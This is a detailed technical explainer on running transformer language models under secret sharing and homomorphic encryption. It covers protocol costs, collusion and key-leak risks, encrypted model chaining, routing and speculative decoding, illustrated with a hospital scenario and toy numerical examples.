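If the model's weights are public, the servers can multiply hidden states by them without exchanging messages, because (X₁ + X₂)W is the same as X₁W + X₂W. If the weights are secret, the servers hold shares of them too and need triples. Attention scores always need triples, since the queries and keys are both secret. Triples also work on whole matrices, so the servers can multiply two matrices in a single round of messages.

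Each server can add a layer's input to its output and take the mean in layer normalisation using only its own share of the data, but dividing by the standard deviation requires the servers to communicate.

Softmax and GELU need the most messages. Softmax must find the largest score in each row, compute exponentials by repeated squaring, and divide. GELU needs either one long polynomial or several short ones, with comparisons to choose between them. Comparisons take many messages because a server can't tell the size of a number from its share. In CrypTen, the secret-sharing software that *MPCFormer* uses, an addition takes no rounds of messages, a multiplication takes one, and a comparison takes seven.

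The amount of work also grows quickly with the length of the text. BERT-Base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a text of 512 tokens produces about 38 million attention scores. *MPCFormer* reports that one run on a text of this length took 59 seconds, compared with less than one second without protection. The servers exchanged 50.3 gigabytes for softmax, 14.8 for GELU and 3.5 for the matrix products.

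### Cheaper nonlinear functions

One remedy is to replace the functions with simpler ones. *MPCFormer* tested two substitutes for softmax:

- ReLU form: ReLU(xᵢ) / Σ ReLU(xⱼ)
- Quadratic form: (xᵢ + c)² / Σ (xⱼ + c)²

The ReLU form still needs comparisons, while the quadratic form needs only multiplications and a division. Neither approximates softmax closely. For scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, the ReLU form gives 1 and 0, and the quadratic form with c = 5 gives 0.66 and 0.34. The quadratic form can also give a lower score more weight than a higher one, because any score below −5 gains weight as it falls. *MPCFormer* replaced GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which equals 0.5 at x = 0, where GELU is zero.

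A model trained with the original functions therefore performs badly after the swap and needs retraining. *MPCFormer* uses knowledge distillation, starting the altered model from the original's weights and training it to reproduce the original's embeddings, attention matrices, hidden states and final predictions. The original BERT-Base averaged 82.8 across eight GLUE tasks. Using both quadratic functions with ordinary retraining lowered the average to 60.9 and the grammar score to zero. Distillation raised the average to 80.3, and the altered model ran 2.2 times as fast as the original when both ran on shares.

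Distillation needs examples of the task, a reasonable requirement for a classifier but a harder one to meet for a medical model that must answer any question. Other systems keep the exponential and approximate it closely. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) lists PUMA, CipherGPT and BumbleBee among those that need no retraining. BumbleBee approximates the exponential by repeated squaring, as encrypted transformers do under CKKS. According to *SecMoE* (2026), BumbleBee treats the exponential of anything below −13 as zero and needs only six squarings for the rest, with an average error of less than a thousandth.

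Function secret sharing speeds up comparisons by splitting a function between the servers instead of the data. Suppose the servers need to know whether a shared number x is below 10. A dealer picks a random mask, say 61, and gives each server a key for testing whether the masked number lies between 61 and 70. Neither key reveals the range. If x is 7, the servers open the masked number, 68, and each applies its key to it. Each gets a random-looking bit, and the two bits differ only if x is below 10. The servers need to exchange messages only to open the masked number.

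*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) extends this idea to a lookup that gives the servers shares of the right polynomial's coefficients without revealing which polynomial it is. With one GPU per server, BERT-Base processed 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds and the servers exchanged 0.89 gigabytes. The nonlinear steps that *FuseFSS* speeds up took 42% of the time, down from 56% in Sigma, the system it builds on. Finding the largest score takes about half of the remaining softmax time.

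These results exclude preparation. Each run uses up 13.7 gigabytes of keys and other random material, which a dealer must create and deliver in advance. The 1.15-second time also assumes a very fast connection. Ma and colleagues project 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds over a longer-distance link.

### Combining shares with homomorphic encryption

Hybrid protocols use homomorphic encryption for matrix products, which it handles with few messages, and secret sharing for comparisons, which it handles without long polynomials. The two parties are usually the hospital and the medical company, so no second company is needed. The company keeps its weights, and the hospital's computer takes part in every layer.

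In systems such as BOLT and BumbleBee, the company multiplies encrypted hidden states by its plaintext weights to get queries, keys and values, and the two parties then turn the results into shares. Attention scores again have four parts, and each party can compute one of them alone. The other two parts combine shares from both parties. *SecDTD* (2026) describes computing these by having one party encrypt its share and the other multiply the ciphertext by its own share, which it can treat as plaintext. Softmax, GELU and normalisation then run on shares.

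This arrangement still has two bottlenecks, computation and network traffic. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation*, found that matrix products took 74.5% of BOLT's running time on a local network but caused 1.2% of its traffic, while softmax and GELU caused 82% of the traffic. Later systems have mostly focused on reducing traffic. *CryptoGen* (2026), which extends the hybrid approach to generating text, saves a round of messages in GELU by rewriting a fourth-degree polynomial as one quadratic inside another.

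### EncFormer, step by step

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses CKKS for the matrix products. The hospital again holds the secret key and the company holds the model. Both parties know the model's architecture. Each layer switches from ciphertexts to shares and back four times, once each for softmax, GELU and the two normalisations.

To turn a ciphertext into shares, the company adds a random mask to it and sends the result to the hospital. Suppose the hidden value is 7, the mask is 61, and arithmetic is modulo 100. The hospital decrypts 68 and keeps it as its share, while the company keeps −61, which is equivalent to 39. The shares add up to 107, which is equivalent to 7. The hospital decrypts a value at every switch, but sees only masked values. The parties then run a short protocol to convert their shares from the CKKS modulus to 2⁴³, the modulus they use for secret sharing.

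To turn their shares back into a ciphertext, the parties first convert them to the CKKS modulus. The hospital encrypts its share and sends it to the company, which adds its own share to the ciphertext. This produces a fresh ciphertext with its levels restored, so *EncFormer* never has to bootstrap.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the data sent at each boundary in two ways. Each ciphertext carries two vectors, one in the real parts of its slots and one in the imaginary parts. The company also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus before sending it, because a ciphertext that the hospital will decrypt immediately needs no spare levels. In a test with two vectors, switching to shares and back required sending 6.4 megabytes instead of 21.

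The nonlinear functions are also simpler than the originals:

- **Softmax** becomes (x + c)⁵ divided by a fixed public number. This removes the exponential, the search for the largest score and the division by a secret sum, and leaves three rounds of messages.
- **Layer normalisation** divides by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation, so it needs no messages apart from the conversions.
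- **GELU** becomes zero below −2.7, x above 2.7 and a fourth-degree polynomial in between. The company evaluates the polynomial under CKKS, and the parties use shares only to select the right piece, which takes four rounds.

That makes seven rounds per layer, not counting the conversions. Zhu and colleagues count 18 for BOLT and 30 for BLB, a more recent hybrid.

*EncFormer*'s security theorem assumes that CKKS ciphertexts reveal nothing without the key, and that the secret-sharing protocols and the conversions are secure against semi-honest parties. Under these assumptions, the company learns nothing about the question, and the hospital learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. The proof uses a simulator, an algorithm that is given only what one party is supposed to know and produces a fake record of the messages that party receives. If no practical test can tell the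 fake record from a real one, the party learns nothing extra from the real messages. Zhu and colleagues describe such a simulator for each stage and replace the real stages with simulated ones, one at a time. The theorem does not cover a company that deviates from the protocol.

The tests used one A100 GPU for the computation. The table gives the time in minutes for one pass through each model:

| Network speed and round-trip delay | GPT-2, 64 tokens | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | BERT-Large, 128 tokens |
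|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s, 0.3 ms | 1.6 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 400 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 2.0 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| 100 Mbit/s, 4 ms | 3.2 | 4.6 | 12.8 |
| 100 Mbit/s, 80 ms | 6.0 | 8.9 | 20.6 |

BERT-Base takes 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so *EncFormer* is roughly 30,000 times slower. It exchanges about 2.4 gigabytes per run, compared with 64 for BOLT and 6 for BumbleBee. Zhu and colleagues calculated the network delays from the number of bytes and rounds, and took the older systems' results from the original papers, which used different hardware. In a fairer test, *EncFormer* used the same CKKS software as Thor, which relies on homomorphic encryption alone, and was 3.5 times as fast on the quickest network and 2.9 times as fast on the slowest. Thor spent more than half its time on bootstrapping.

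On three GLUE tasks, *EncFormer* scored 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points below an ordinary BERT-Base. An unencrypted model with the same simplified functions scored within 0.6 points of the encrypted one, so most of the loss seems to come from the simplifications. Like *MPCFormer*, *EncFormer* must be distilled separately for each task.

The matrix products remain the slowest part. Yang, Liu and Yao (2026), in *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference*, note that they account for more than 75% of *EncFormer*'s time on a long-distance network, and propose doing the encrypted part before the question arrives. Suppose the company's weight is 5. In advance, the hospital encrypts a random mask of 3 and sends it to the company. The company multiplies it by 5, subtracts its own random number, 4, and returns the encrypted result, which the hospital decrypts as 11.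 When the real input arrives and is 7, the hospital sends only 7 − 3 = 4. The company computes 4 × 5 + 4 = 24. The two parties now hold 11 and 24, which add up to 35, the product of 5 and 7. The question is masked in this step but never encrypted. Yang and colleagues calculated the savings but have not yet published measurements from a full system.

### Who must not collude

*FuseFSS* is much faster than *EncFormer* partly because it requires more trust. It assumes public weights, two servers that never pool their shares, and a dealer. The dealer could expose private data. In the multiplication example, both servers know that x − a is 4, so a dealer who told either one that a was 3 would reveal x. Ma and colleagues call their dealer "conceptual" and do not specify who would fill the role.

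Some systems use three servers instead. PUMA, which ran LLaMA-7B in about five minutes, gives each server two of the three shares of every number, so any two servers can recover the data. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) notes that a dealer or third server greatly reduces the work of multiplying matrices, but that the required trust "is sometimes considered unrealistic in practice". Hybrid schemes between a hospital and one company avoid this problem because the hospital has no reason to help the company read the hospital's data.

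The assumption is easier to meet when models collaborate, because separate organisations already run them and nobody has to set up a second company just to hold shares. The medical and checking companies have their own staff and may have their own data centres, so an intruder or dishonest employee at one of them gets only random numbers. If the medical company also splits its weights between the servers, the same separation protects its model.

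Separate companies can still have a common interest. Both might want patient records to train better models, or depend on the same drug manufacturer for income. They could also rent servers from the same cloud provider, whose staff might have access to both shares. Collusion would be hard to detect, because the companies can follow the protocol exactly and compare copies of their shares afterwards. If both companies keep their shares and later merge, the new owner can read every question the hospital sent. A contract can require each company to delete its shares, and the questions stay private if either company does so, but the hospital cannot verify the deletion cryptographically.

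Even without collusion, most of these proofs hold only if both parties follow the protocol. In the multiplication example, if the medical company added 10 to its final share, the hospital would reconstruct 45 instead of 35, and the basic protocol would not reveal the change. Some protocols detect such cheating, but *EncFormer* and *FuseFSS* leave that protection to future work.

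## Handing encrypted results from one model to another

So far, every encrypted result has gone straight back to the hospital. With three companies, the medical model's draft has to reach the checking model first, and it should stay encrypted on the way. Who can read the draft then depends on whose key it is under. There are four main arrangements, shown here for n parties:

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt | How the cost grows |
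|---|---|---|
| One client key for all models | The client | Ciphertexts stay the same size, and each company stores the client's evaluation keys |
| Multi-key encryption, which joins ciphertexts made under different keys | All the key owners together | Each ciphertext has n + 1 parts, and a simple multiplication forms (n + 1)² products |
| A threshold key, split among the participants | Any group of an agreed size | Ciphertexts stay the same size, but setup and decryption need messages from more parties |
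| Key switching, which re-encrypts a result for a chosen recipient | The recipient | Each party whose share is needed sends one message per result |

### One client key for every model

The hospital makes the keys and gives both companies the same evaluation keys, such as those for relinearisation and rotation. In the earlier toy scheme, the ciphertext (417, 412) hides the number 3 under the secret key 7, with arithmetic modulo 1,000 and a scale of 100. Suppose the medical model doubles its input and the checking model adds 1:

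1. The medical company doubles both parts of the ciphertext and gets (834, 824).
2. The checking company adds 100, the scaled form of 1, to the first part and gets (934, 824).
3. The hospital computes 934 + 824 × 7 = 6,702, drops the thousands and reads 702 as 7.02.

Even if the two companies pooled everything they hold, they could not read the record, because neither has the secret key. With real models, the checking company would also have to bootstrap a draft that arrived with few levels left. To do this, its server would need the hospital's full set of evaluation keys. *AEGIS* (2026), a multi-GPU system for encrypted transformers, lists these keys among the three main causes of high memory use.

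A single client key protects the companies less well than it protects the hospital. Suppose the hospital encrypts the number 3, the medical company adds 2 from its confidential trial data, and the checking company adds 4 from its own records. The hospital decrypts a total of 9 and learns only that the companies added 6 between them. However, the ciphertext that the medical company passes to the checking company holds 5. If the checking company sends the hospital a copy, the hospital can decrypt it and work out that the medical company added 2.

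Narasimhan (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, points out the same weakness in studies where several sites send encrypted summaries to one key holder. The software decrypts only the total, but the key holder could decrypt any site's contribution.

### Joining ciphertexts made under different keys

In multi-key encryption, each party makes its own keys, and nobody needs to know in advance who will take part. Suppose the medical company encrypts its 2 under its own secret key, 4, as (602, 150). Before adding this to the hospital's ciphertext, a server gives both the same three-part form:

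- hospital: (417, 412, 0)
- medical company: (602, 0, 150)

The sum is (19, 412, 150). To decrypt it, the hospital multiplies the second part by its key and gets 884 after dropping the thousands. The company multiplies the third part by its own key and gets 600. These two numbers are called partial decryptions. Together with the first part they make 19 + 884 + 600 = 1,503, which stands for 5.03. (In practice, each party adds a small random error to its partial decryption.)

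No group can decrypt the joint result without every key owner's help. But Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Secure Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Application to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that the decryption step leaks data in two well-known multi-key versions of CKKS, published in 2019 and 2023. In the example, an attacker can follow the protocol, keep a copy of the hospital's original ciphertext, and add its first part, 417, to the hospital's partial decryption, 884. This gives 1,301, which stands for 3.01, the hospital's private number.

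The leak occurs because, after a plain addition, the second part of the joint ciphertext still comes from the hospital alone. Wu and colleagues demonstrate this leak for sums. Multiplying ciphertexts mixes the parts, so the same attack would not work directly on a transformer's output.

Their repair, SMHE, adds masks that cancel out in the total. Each party publishes an encryption of zero and an encryption of the random value used to make it. The server combines these with the public keys to build the masks. In simplified form, the masks might add 230 to the hospital's partial decryption and subtract 230 from the company's. An attacker who repeats the trick then gets 531 instead of 301, while the total is still 503. The security proof assumes semi-honest parties.

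Wu and colleagues tested SMHE by training two small image classifiers, not language models, on data from several clients. They reported less than double the overhead of the older schemes. This is true of the larger network, where traffic per round rose from 76.5 to 139.5 megabytes. For the smaller one, both traffic and server time more than doubled, from 7 to 16 megabytes and from 0.97 to 2.17 seconds. The tests measured only additions, so they are of little use for estimating the overhead of a transformer, which also has to multiply ciphertexts.

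### A key split among the participants

With threshold encryption, the parties create one public key together and each keeps a share of the secret key, so nobody ever holds the whole secret key. If the secret key is 7, the shares might be 1 for the hospital, 2 for the medical company and 4 for the checking company. To decrypt (417, 412), each party multiplies 412 by its share. Adding the results to 417 gives 417 + 412 + 824 + 1,648 = 3,301, or 3.01.

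All the data is encrypted under one public key, so the companies can compute on it as they would with a single client key. The medical company's private data is now safer, because when it adds its 2 and passes on an encryption of 5, the hospital and the checking company cannot decrypt the result without the medical company's share of the key. They could still find the 2 by pooling their own inputs, 3 and 4, and subtracting them from the final total of 9. Encryption cannot prevent this, because all the parties agreed to reveal the total.

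Some schemes allow a smaller group to decrypt, so the service keeps running when one party is offline. If any two of the three parties could decrypt, the two companies could read the patient's record without the hospital. The simplest safeguard is to require every share, as Narasimhan's software does. The parties also have to be known in advance, so a new company cannot join later as it could with multi-key encryption. In Wu and colleagues' test, a client took 5.09 seconds to create keys in the threshold scheme and 0.08 seconds in SMHE.

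Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, use threshold keys to let an AI agent judge a document before paying for it. The agent sets up a separate key with each provider, and decryption needs both of them:

1. The agent sends its query to the providers in plaintext.
2. Each provider finds a document and encrypts it under the key it shares with the agent.
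3. The agent computes an encrypted relevance score and an encrypted hash, a short fingerprint of the document.
4. The agent sends both to the provider with its own partial decryptions. The provider completes the decryption and checks that the results do not give the document away.
5. The provider then sends its partial decryptions to the agent, which compares the scores and buys the best document.

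The last two steps must happen in this order, because the check is useless if the provider has already sent its partial decryptions. At one point, the protocol's formal listing reverses them.

For a document of only 32 bytes, the hash took 86.7 seconds, key generation 15.9 seconds, and scoring 0.04 seconds. Each decryption step took at most 0.11 seconds. The system uses BGV, a homomorphic scheme for exact whole-number arithmetic, because CKKS's small errors would make the hash incorrect. Yao and colleagues tested it on random data with a dot product as the score, and did not run a language model. The system protects the provider's document but not the agent's query, so a hospital using it would reveal its question to every provider.

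### Switching a result to the recipient's key

Key switching lets the parties deliver a result to one recipient without reading it. In the threshold example, each party would encrypt its partial decryption (412, 824 or 1,648) under the recipient's public key instead of publishing it. A server would then add these encrypted numbers to 417 and get an encryption of 301 that only the recipient can open. Before the switch, any group large enough to decrypt could read the result.

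A hospital that holds a single key could instead give the server a switching key, which converts results to the checking company's key without further help from the hospital. However, a standard switching key is the old secret key encrypted under the new one, so if the server passed it to the checking company, the company could decrypt it and recover the hospital's secret key.

*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) uses key switching with a threshold version of CKKS. It lets several organisations train a text classifier together without any of them receiving the finished model. Each organisation fine-tunes a public language model, RoBERTa-base, on its own data and uploads an encrypted update to the model's final layer. A server combines the updates without decrypting them.

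To classify a text, an organisation runs RoBERTa in plaintext on its own computer and encrypts the output. The server applies the encrypted final layer and finds the highest-scoring label under encryption. The organisations then switch the encrypted label to the key of the organisation classifying the text. The classifier reached 61% to 79% accuracy across four text tasks and one image task, compared with 20% to 48% for organisations training alone.

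With ten organisations, all of which must take part in decryption, a query took 443 seconds on one processor core when there were four possible labels and 1,713 seconds when there were 100. Kanpak and colleagues project that a GPU would cut these times to 56 and 255 seconds. Finding the best label takes nearly all of the time. Key switching takes less than a second even with 20 organisations, and each extra participant adds 0.5 MiB to a query's 13.5 MiB of traffic.

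With threshold encryption, the key holders can also restore a ciphertext's levels together by exchanging messages, which is faster than having the server bootstrap it. With four labels, finding the best one took 31 seconds this way and 401 seconds with bootstrapping. But a single answer with 100 labels required about 1.6 gibibytes of traffic, so Kanpak and colleagues chose bootstrapping. Two transformers in a row would need to restore levels far more often, so the choice would affect their running time and traffic even more.

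### Helping to decrypt an unknown result

A party that helps to decrypt or switch a result usually cannot tell what the result is. In HE-OFT, a dishonest server could submit the encrypted final layer in place of a label. Kanpak and colleagues prove that, if the encryption is secure, the organisations could not detect this substitution from the ciphertext. With four labels, the whole layer fits into one ciphertext, so a single request could expose the model. Their security proofs therefore require the server to follow the protocol.

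*SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the same attack on multi-key encryption. A client and a model provider each hold a key, and a rented server runs the encrypted model on the client's encrypted data. If the server colludes with the client, it can return the encrypted weights instead of the answer. The provider then unknowingly helps the client decrypt the provider's model.

In Sperling and Kulkarni's defence, the provider hides test inputs in secret slots of the ciphertext and helps decrypt the answer only if the test results are right. They calculate a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance that an attack on a network with 32,000 parameters would go unnoticed. They did not test a language model, and this network is tiny by comparison.

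The providers in Yao and colleagues' system have an easier solution because they are allowed to see the score before the agent does. The medical company could not check the hospital's answer this way without reading it.

### When a decrypted answer reveals the key

With CKKS, publishing even an honest decryption can expose the secret key. Suppose the hospital decrypts (417, 412) to 301 and publishes the result as 3.01. Anyone who has the ciphertext can subtract 417 from 301 to get −116, which is 884 modulo 1,000. The secret key times 412 must therefore end in 884, and the only single-digit key that fits is 7.

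In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that this attack works against the real scheme. The decrypted polynomial is c₀ + c₁·s, so an attacker who knows both parts of the ciphertext can solve for s. Exact schemes avoid this particular attack by removing the error before outputting a result. If the hospital had published exactly 3, the attacker would have computed 883, which fits no key.

The usual definition of security assumes that the attacker never sees a decrypted result, so it does not cover the attack. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition, which *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) explains. Under it, the attacker may ask for decryptions, but only of properly made ciphertexts whose correct result it already knows. The only new information it gets is the error, and in CKKS that is enough to find the key.

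A hospital that holds the only key and keeps its answers private is not exposed to this attack. With shared decryption, however, the parties that receive results often handle the ciphertexts too. The partial decryptions also reveal the key shares. The medical company's partial decryption was 824, so anyone who knows the 412 in the ciphertext can work out that its share is 2.

The remedy is to add fresh random noise to every result before releasing it. Li, Micciancio and two co-authors analysed this method in 2022. If the hospital added 4, it would publish 305, or 3.05, and the smallest key that fits would be 24. With shared decryption, each party adds noise to its own contribution. The noise must be large enough to hide the error, but it makes the answer less precise.

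HE-OFT shows how hard it is to satisfy both conditions. At 128-bit security, its proof requires noise about 2⁶⁴ times as large as the ciphertext's own error, but the tested version used noise only eight times as large as the error of a fresh encryption. A participant could send the same query about 500,000 times and average out the noise. If the server shared its ciphertexts, the participant could then recover the joint secret key.

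Kanpak and colleagues recommend rejecting repeated queries and using much more noise. In a test with the extra noise, all 150 key switches still returned the right label. The proof requires even more noise, which would make the answer unrecoverable at their settings. Larger settings would solve the problem but require more computation at every step.

A language model that released its answer one token at a time would need noise for every token. According to Kanpak and colleagues, each doubling of the number of results reduces precision by half a bit. A 500-token answer would therefore lose about four and a half more bits of precision than a single token. That loss is probably acceptable, because a token's number can tolerate far more noise than a hidden state.

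### From one model's vocabulary to another's

HE-OFT, SMHE, SONNI and the retrieval system do not run a language model on encrypted text. HE-OFT comes closest, but RoBERTa itself runs in plaintext. Connecting two encrypted language models raises further problems that a shared key does not solve.

The models may have different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The medical model might treat "kidneys" as one token, while the checking model splits it into "kid" and "neys". Software normally turns the first model's tokens back into text and splits the text again with the second model's tokeniser. Under encryption, it would have to do this without seeing the letters or knowing how many tokens would result.

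The simplest solution is for the hospital to decrypt the draft, split it into tokens again and encrypt the checking model's embeddings of those tokens. With a threshold key, the other parties would first switch the draft to the hospital's key. Re-encrypting gives the checking company fresh ciphertexts with all their levels and removes the accumulated errors. But the hospital must be online and have the checking model's embedding table. It also sees the draft before the checking model has approved it, which the medical company may not want.

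If the draft has to stay encrypted, the checking company can prepare a table that maps each token in the medical model's vocabulary to the embeddings of the matching tokens in the checking model's vocabulary. The company then multiplies the encrypted one-hot vector for each token in the draft by this table. Every entry must be the same length, so the entry for a short word would include blanks that the checking model has to ignore even though their positions are encrypted. Converting each token separately may also produce different tokens from tokenising whole sentences, so the checking model could receive input unlike its training data. Using the same tokeniser for both models avoids the conversion, but the companies would have to agree on it before training.

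The medical model must also choose each token, through an encrypted search or a round trip to the hospital, before the checking model can use it. Passing hidden states instead would avoid this step, but the two models may use vectors of different lengths. A hidden state has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B and 768 in BERT-Base. A matrix of about 3.1 million numbers could convert one into the other, and multiplying by it would use only one level if the company knew the matrix. The companies would first have to train the matrix on examples from both models. They would need to do this even if the vectors had the same length, because the numbers represent different things in each model. They would also need matching encryption settings and might have to rearrange the slots.

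Numerical errors carry over as well. In the toy chain, doubling the input also doubled the error, from 0.01 to 0.02. Choosing a token removes such errors if the best score is clearly ahead. In HE-OFT, the encrypted search was accurate to 0.00007, while the smallest gap between the top two scores was 0.0068, so it picked the right label. When two tokens are almost tied, a small error can change the choice and the text that follows. Errors in hidden states go straight to the checking model, where they could push a value outside the range of a polynomial approximation.

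## Dividing a task among models under encryption

In the hospital's case, three models work one after another, each with its own job. Alternatively, a router can choose one of several models for each question, a small model can draft text for a larger one to check, several servers can each run part of a very large model, or several models can vote on an answer. Researchers have built encrypted versions of routing, drafting and splitting a model, and an encrypted vote among several prompts to one model. Routing, drafting and splitting save work by treating some inputs differently from others, so an observer who sees only the amount of work may learn something about the input.

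### Routing to a model of the right size

*SecureRouter* has a pool of three BERT models with about 4.4 million, 110 million and 340 million parameters. On secret shares, the largest takes 49 times as long as the smallest, so sending easy inputs to a small model can save a lot of time. The protocol has five steps:

1. The client computes an embedding of its text and sends one share to each of two servers, which must not collude.
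2. The servers run the router, a small neural network whose weights are also secret-shared. It gives each model a score.
3. The servers find the highest score under MPC. Each gets a share of the chosen model's number.
4. They use oblivious transfer to fetch shares of that model's weights.
5. They run the model on the client's shares and return two shares of the answer, which the client adds together.

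During training, the router incurs a penalty for wrong answers, for choosing slow models and for sending everything to the same model. The penalty for slow models reduces accuracy somewhat. In one test on detecting paraphrases, the researchers reversed this penalty so that the largest model received the smallest one. The router then sent that model 90.4% of the inputs instead of 61.8%, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 88.0%.

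The most detailed results are for RTE, a GLUE task that asks whether one text supports another. The choices and running times combine as follows:

| Component | Share of inputs | Time per use | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 16.9% | 4.11 s | 0.69 s |
| BERT-Base | 28.3% | 69.71 s | 19.73 s |
| BERT-Large | 54.8% | 199.78 s | 109.48 s |
| Router | 100% | 4.17 s | 4.17 s |

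The contributions add up to 134.07 seconds, close to the reported average of 133.92. This routing is 1.49 times as fast as using BERT-Large for everything, and accuracy falls only from 75.45% to 75.09%. BERT-Large accounts for most of the time, so the speedup would be only a factor of 1.82 even if the router and the two smaller models took no time.

Across eight tasks, the speedups over BERT-Large range from 1.16 to 1.95. The researchers projected these figures from each model's measured running time and the router's choices on the test data. Their formula includes the router's running time but omits the fourth step, fetching the weights. An oblivious transfer sends every option in masked form, so the servers would have to transfer the weights of all three models. At eight bytes per weight, that is at least 3.6 gigabytes, which would take about three seconds on the 10-gigabit network used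 in the tests. The omission therefore probably makes little difference to the speedups.

*SecureRouter*'s claim to hide the choice of model is harder to accept. BERT-Tiny exchanges 1.86 gigabytes per input, BERT-Base 58.50 and BERT-Large 156.31, so anyone who can count the bytes passing between the servers can tell which model is running. The servers can tell even without counting, because they must know how many layers to compute and how large the matrices are, and BERT-Tiny has two layers while BERT-Large has 24. Oblivious transfer hides which weights the servers fetch, but it does not hide these dimensions.

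Padding would hide the choice by making every run look like BERT-Large, but it would also remove the time saved by routing. Each input would take about 204 seconds including the router, slightly longer than using BERT-Large with no router.

In this system, the router's choice of model reveals roughly how difficult an input is, which may not matter much to a hospital. A choice between a cancer model and a kidney model would reveal more, but oblivious transfer could hide it if both models had the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes, because they would then produce the same traffic. The router would then improve the answers but save no time. Both servers would also need shares of every model in the pool, so rival companies would have to agree to split their weights between the same two operators.

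### Routing to another company's model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, designed PPRoute to hide the question from a routing company that chooses among other providers' models. The user and the routing company jointly run a small transformer under MPC to turn the question into a vector. The company prepares a vector for each model in advance. The router shortlists the models whose vectors are most similar to the question's, then picks the one with the best balance of similarity and price.

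Making the shortlist normally requires many comparisons in sequence, which is slow on shares. PPRoute instead compares every pair of models at the same time. To shortlist the best k of n models, the router keeps those that score higher than at least n − k others. For example, if four models have similarity scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, they outscore 0, 3, 1 and 2 others respectively, so a shortlist of two contains the second and fourth.

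The servers can count the wins without exchanging messages, because counting only requires adding shares. The number of rounds therefore stays the same as models are added, although the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. In a test that shortlisted four models, PPRoute needed 52 rounds, 10 megabytes and 0.25 seconds. Searching for the maximum four times took 130 rounds and 0.60 seconds. An optimised bubble sort sent only 0.3 megabytes but took 6,976 rounds and 10.6 seconds.

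The complete routing decision took 9.4 seconds instead of 199 on one benchmark, and speedups across all tests ranged from 19 to 23 times. Almost all of the gain came from replacing softmax with the ReLU form that *MPCFormer* had already tested, which cut the small transformer's time from 189.3 to 8.4 seconds. The new shortlisting method contributed little. After retraining, the router chose nearly as well as an unencrypted one, with a best accuracy of 56.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 56.8% for the unencrypted router.

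PPRoute's protocol ends when the router has chosen a model, and Wu and colleagues do not describe how the question then reaches that model. Their pools include models available only through paid APIs, which ordinarily accept readable text, so the customer would have to send the question to the chosen provider in plaintext. PPRoute would hide the hospital's record from the routing company but not from the medical company. Someone watching the hospital's network connection could also see which provider it contacted next.

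### Drafting tokens for another model to check

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them all in one pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one rejected, replaces the rejected token and discards the rest. This speeds up ordinary text generation because the large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one.

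The drafts can expose private data even if the final answer does not. Suppose a small model on the hospital's computer can read the patient's record, while a large cloud model sees only the question. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement by planting a random six-digit code in a private document and asking for it. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions, rejected drafts exposed all six digits to the cloud.

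Their own remedy, ADLER, works without encryption. The cloud model sends its most likely next tokens with their probabilities, and the client combines these with its local model's predictions and sends back only the answer so far. The cloud reads the answer but never receives a rejected draft. ADLER can also limit how much the answer reveals. It was tested on maths problems with the numbers removed from the cloud's copy. With no limit, a small local model's accuracy rose from 41% to 83%, compared with 92% when the client uploaded the full problem. With a tight limit, accuracy stayed close to what the cloud model achieved without the numbers. A hospital that wants to keep the answer private therefore needs a way to check drafts under encryption.

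*An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the client drafts tokens on its own computer with a public model. The client and the company then run the company's private model on those tokens using a hybrid of homomorphic encryption and secret sharing. Checking several tokens together is more worthwhile here than in ordinary computing, because the number of message rounds barely changes and the extra tokens fill ciphertext slots that would otherwise be empty. On FLAN-T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters, processing eight tokens took 1.2 times as long as processing one, and sixteen took 1.5 times as long.

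The acceptance rule compares two probabilities for each drafted token: q from the public model and p from the private one. The system accepts the token with probability:

min(1, p / q)

After a rejection, it draws a replacement token with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the same rule for unencrypted models. The rule requires both models to use the same vocabulary.

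Suppose a sentence about the antibiotic dose can continue with one of three tokens:

| Token | Public model (q) | Private model (p) | Chance of acceptance if drafted | Chance as a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reduce | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| keep | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The public model drafts "reduce" 60% of the time, and the system rejects half of those drafts. Every rejection produces "keep", which raises the probability of "keep" from 0.3 to 0.6. "Reduce" ends up with 0.3 and "stop" with 0.1. These are exactly the private model's probabilities, so a poor public model slows generation but does not make the answers worse.

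The division p / q would be slow under encryption. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the client instead draws a random number r between 0 and 1, and the system rejects the token if r × q is at least p. For "reduce", where p is 0.3, the system rejects the token if r is 0.7, because r × q is 0.42, and accepts it if r is 0.4, because r × q is 0.24. The client knows r and q, so it can multiply them itself.

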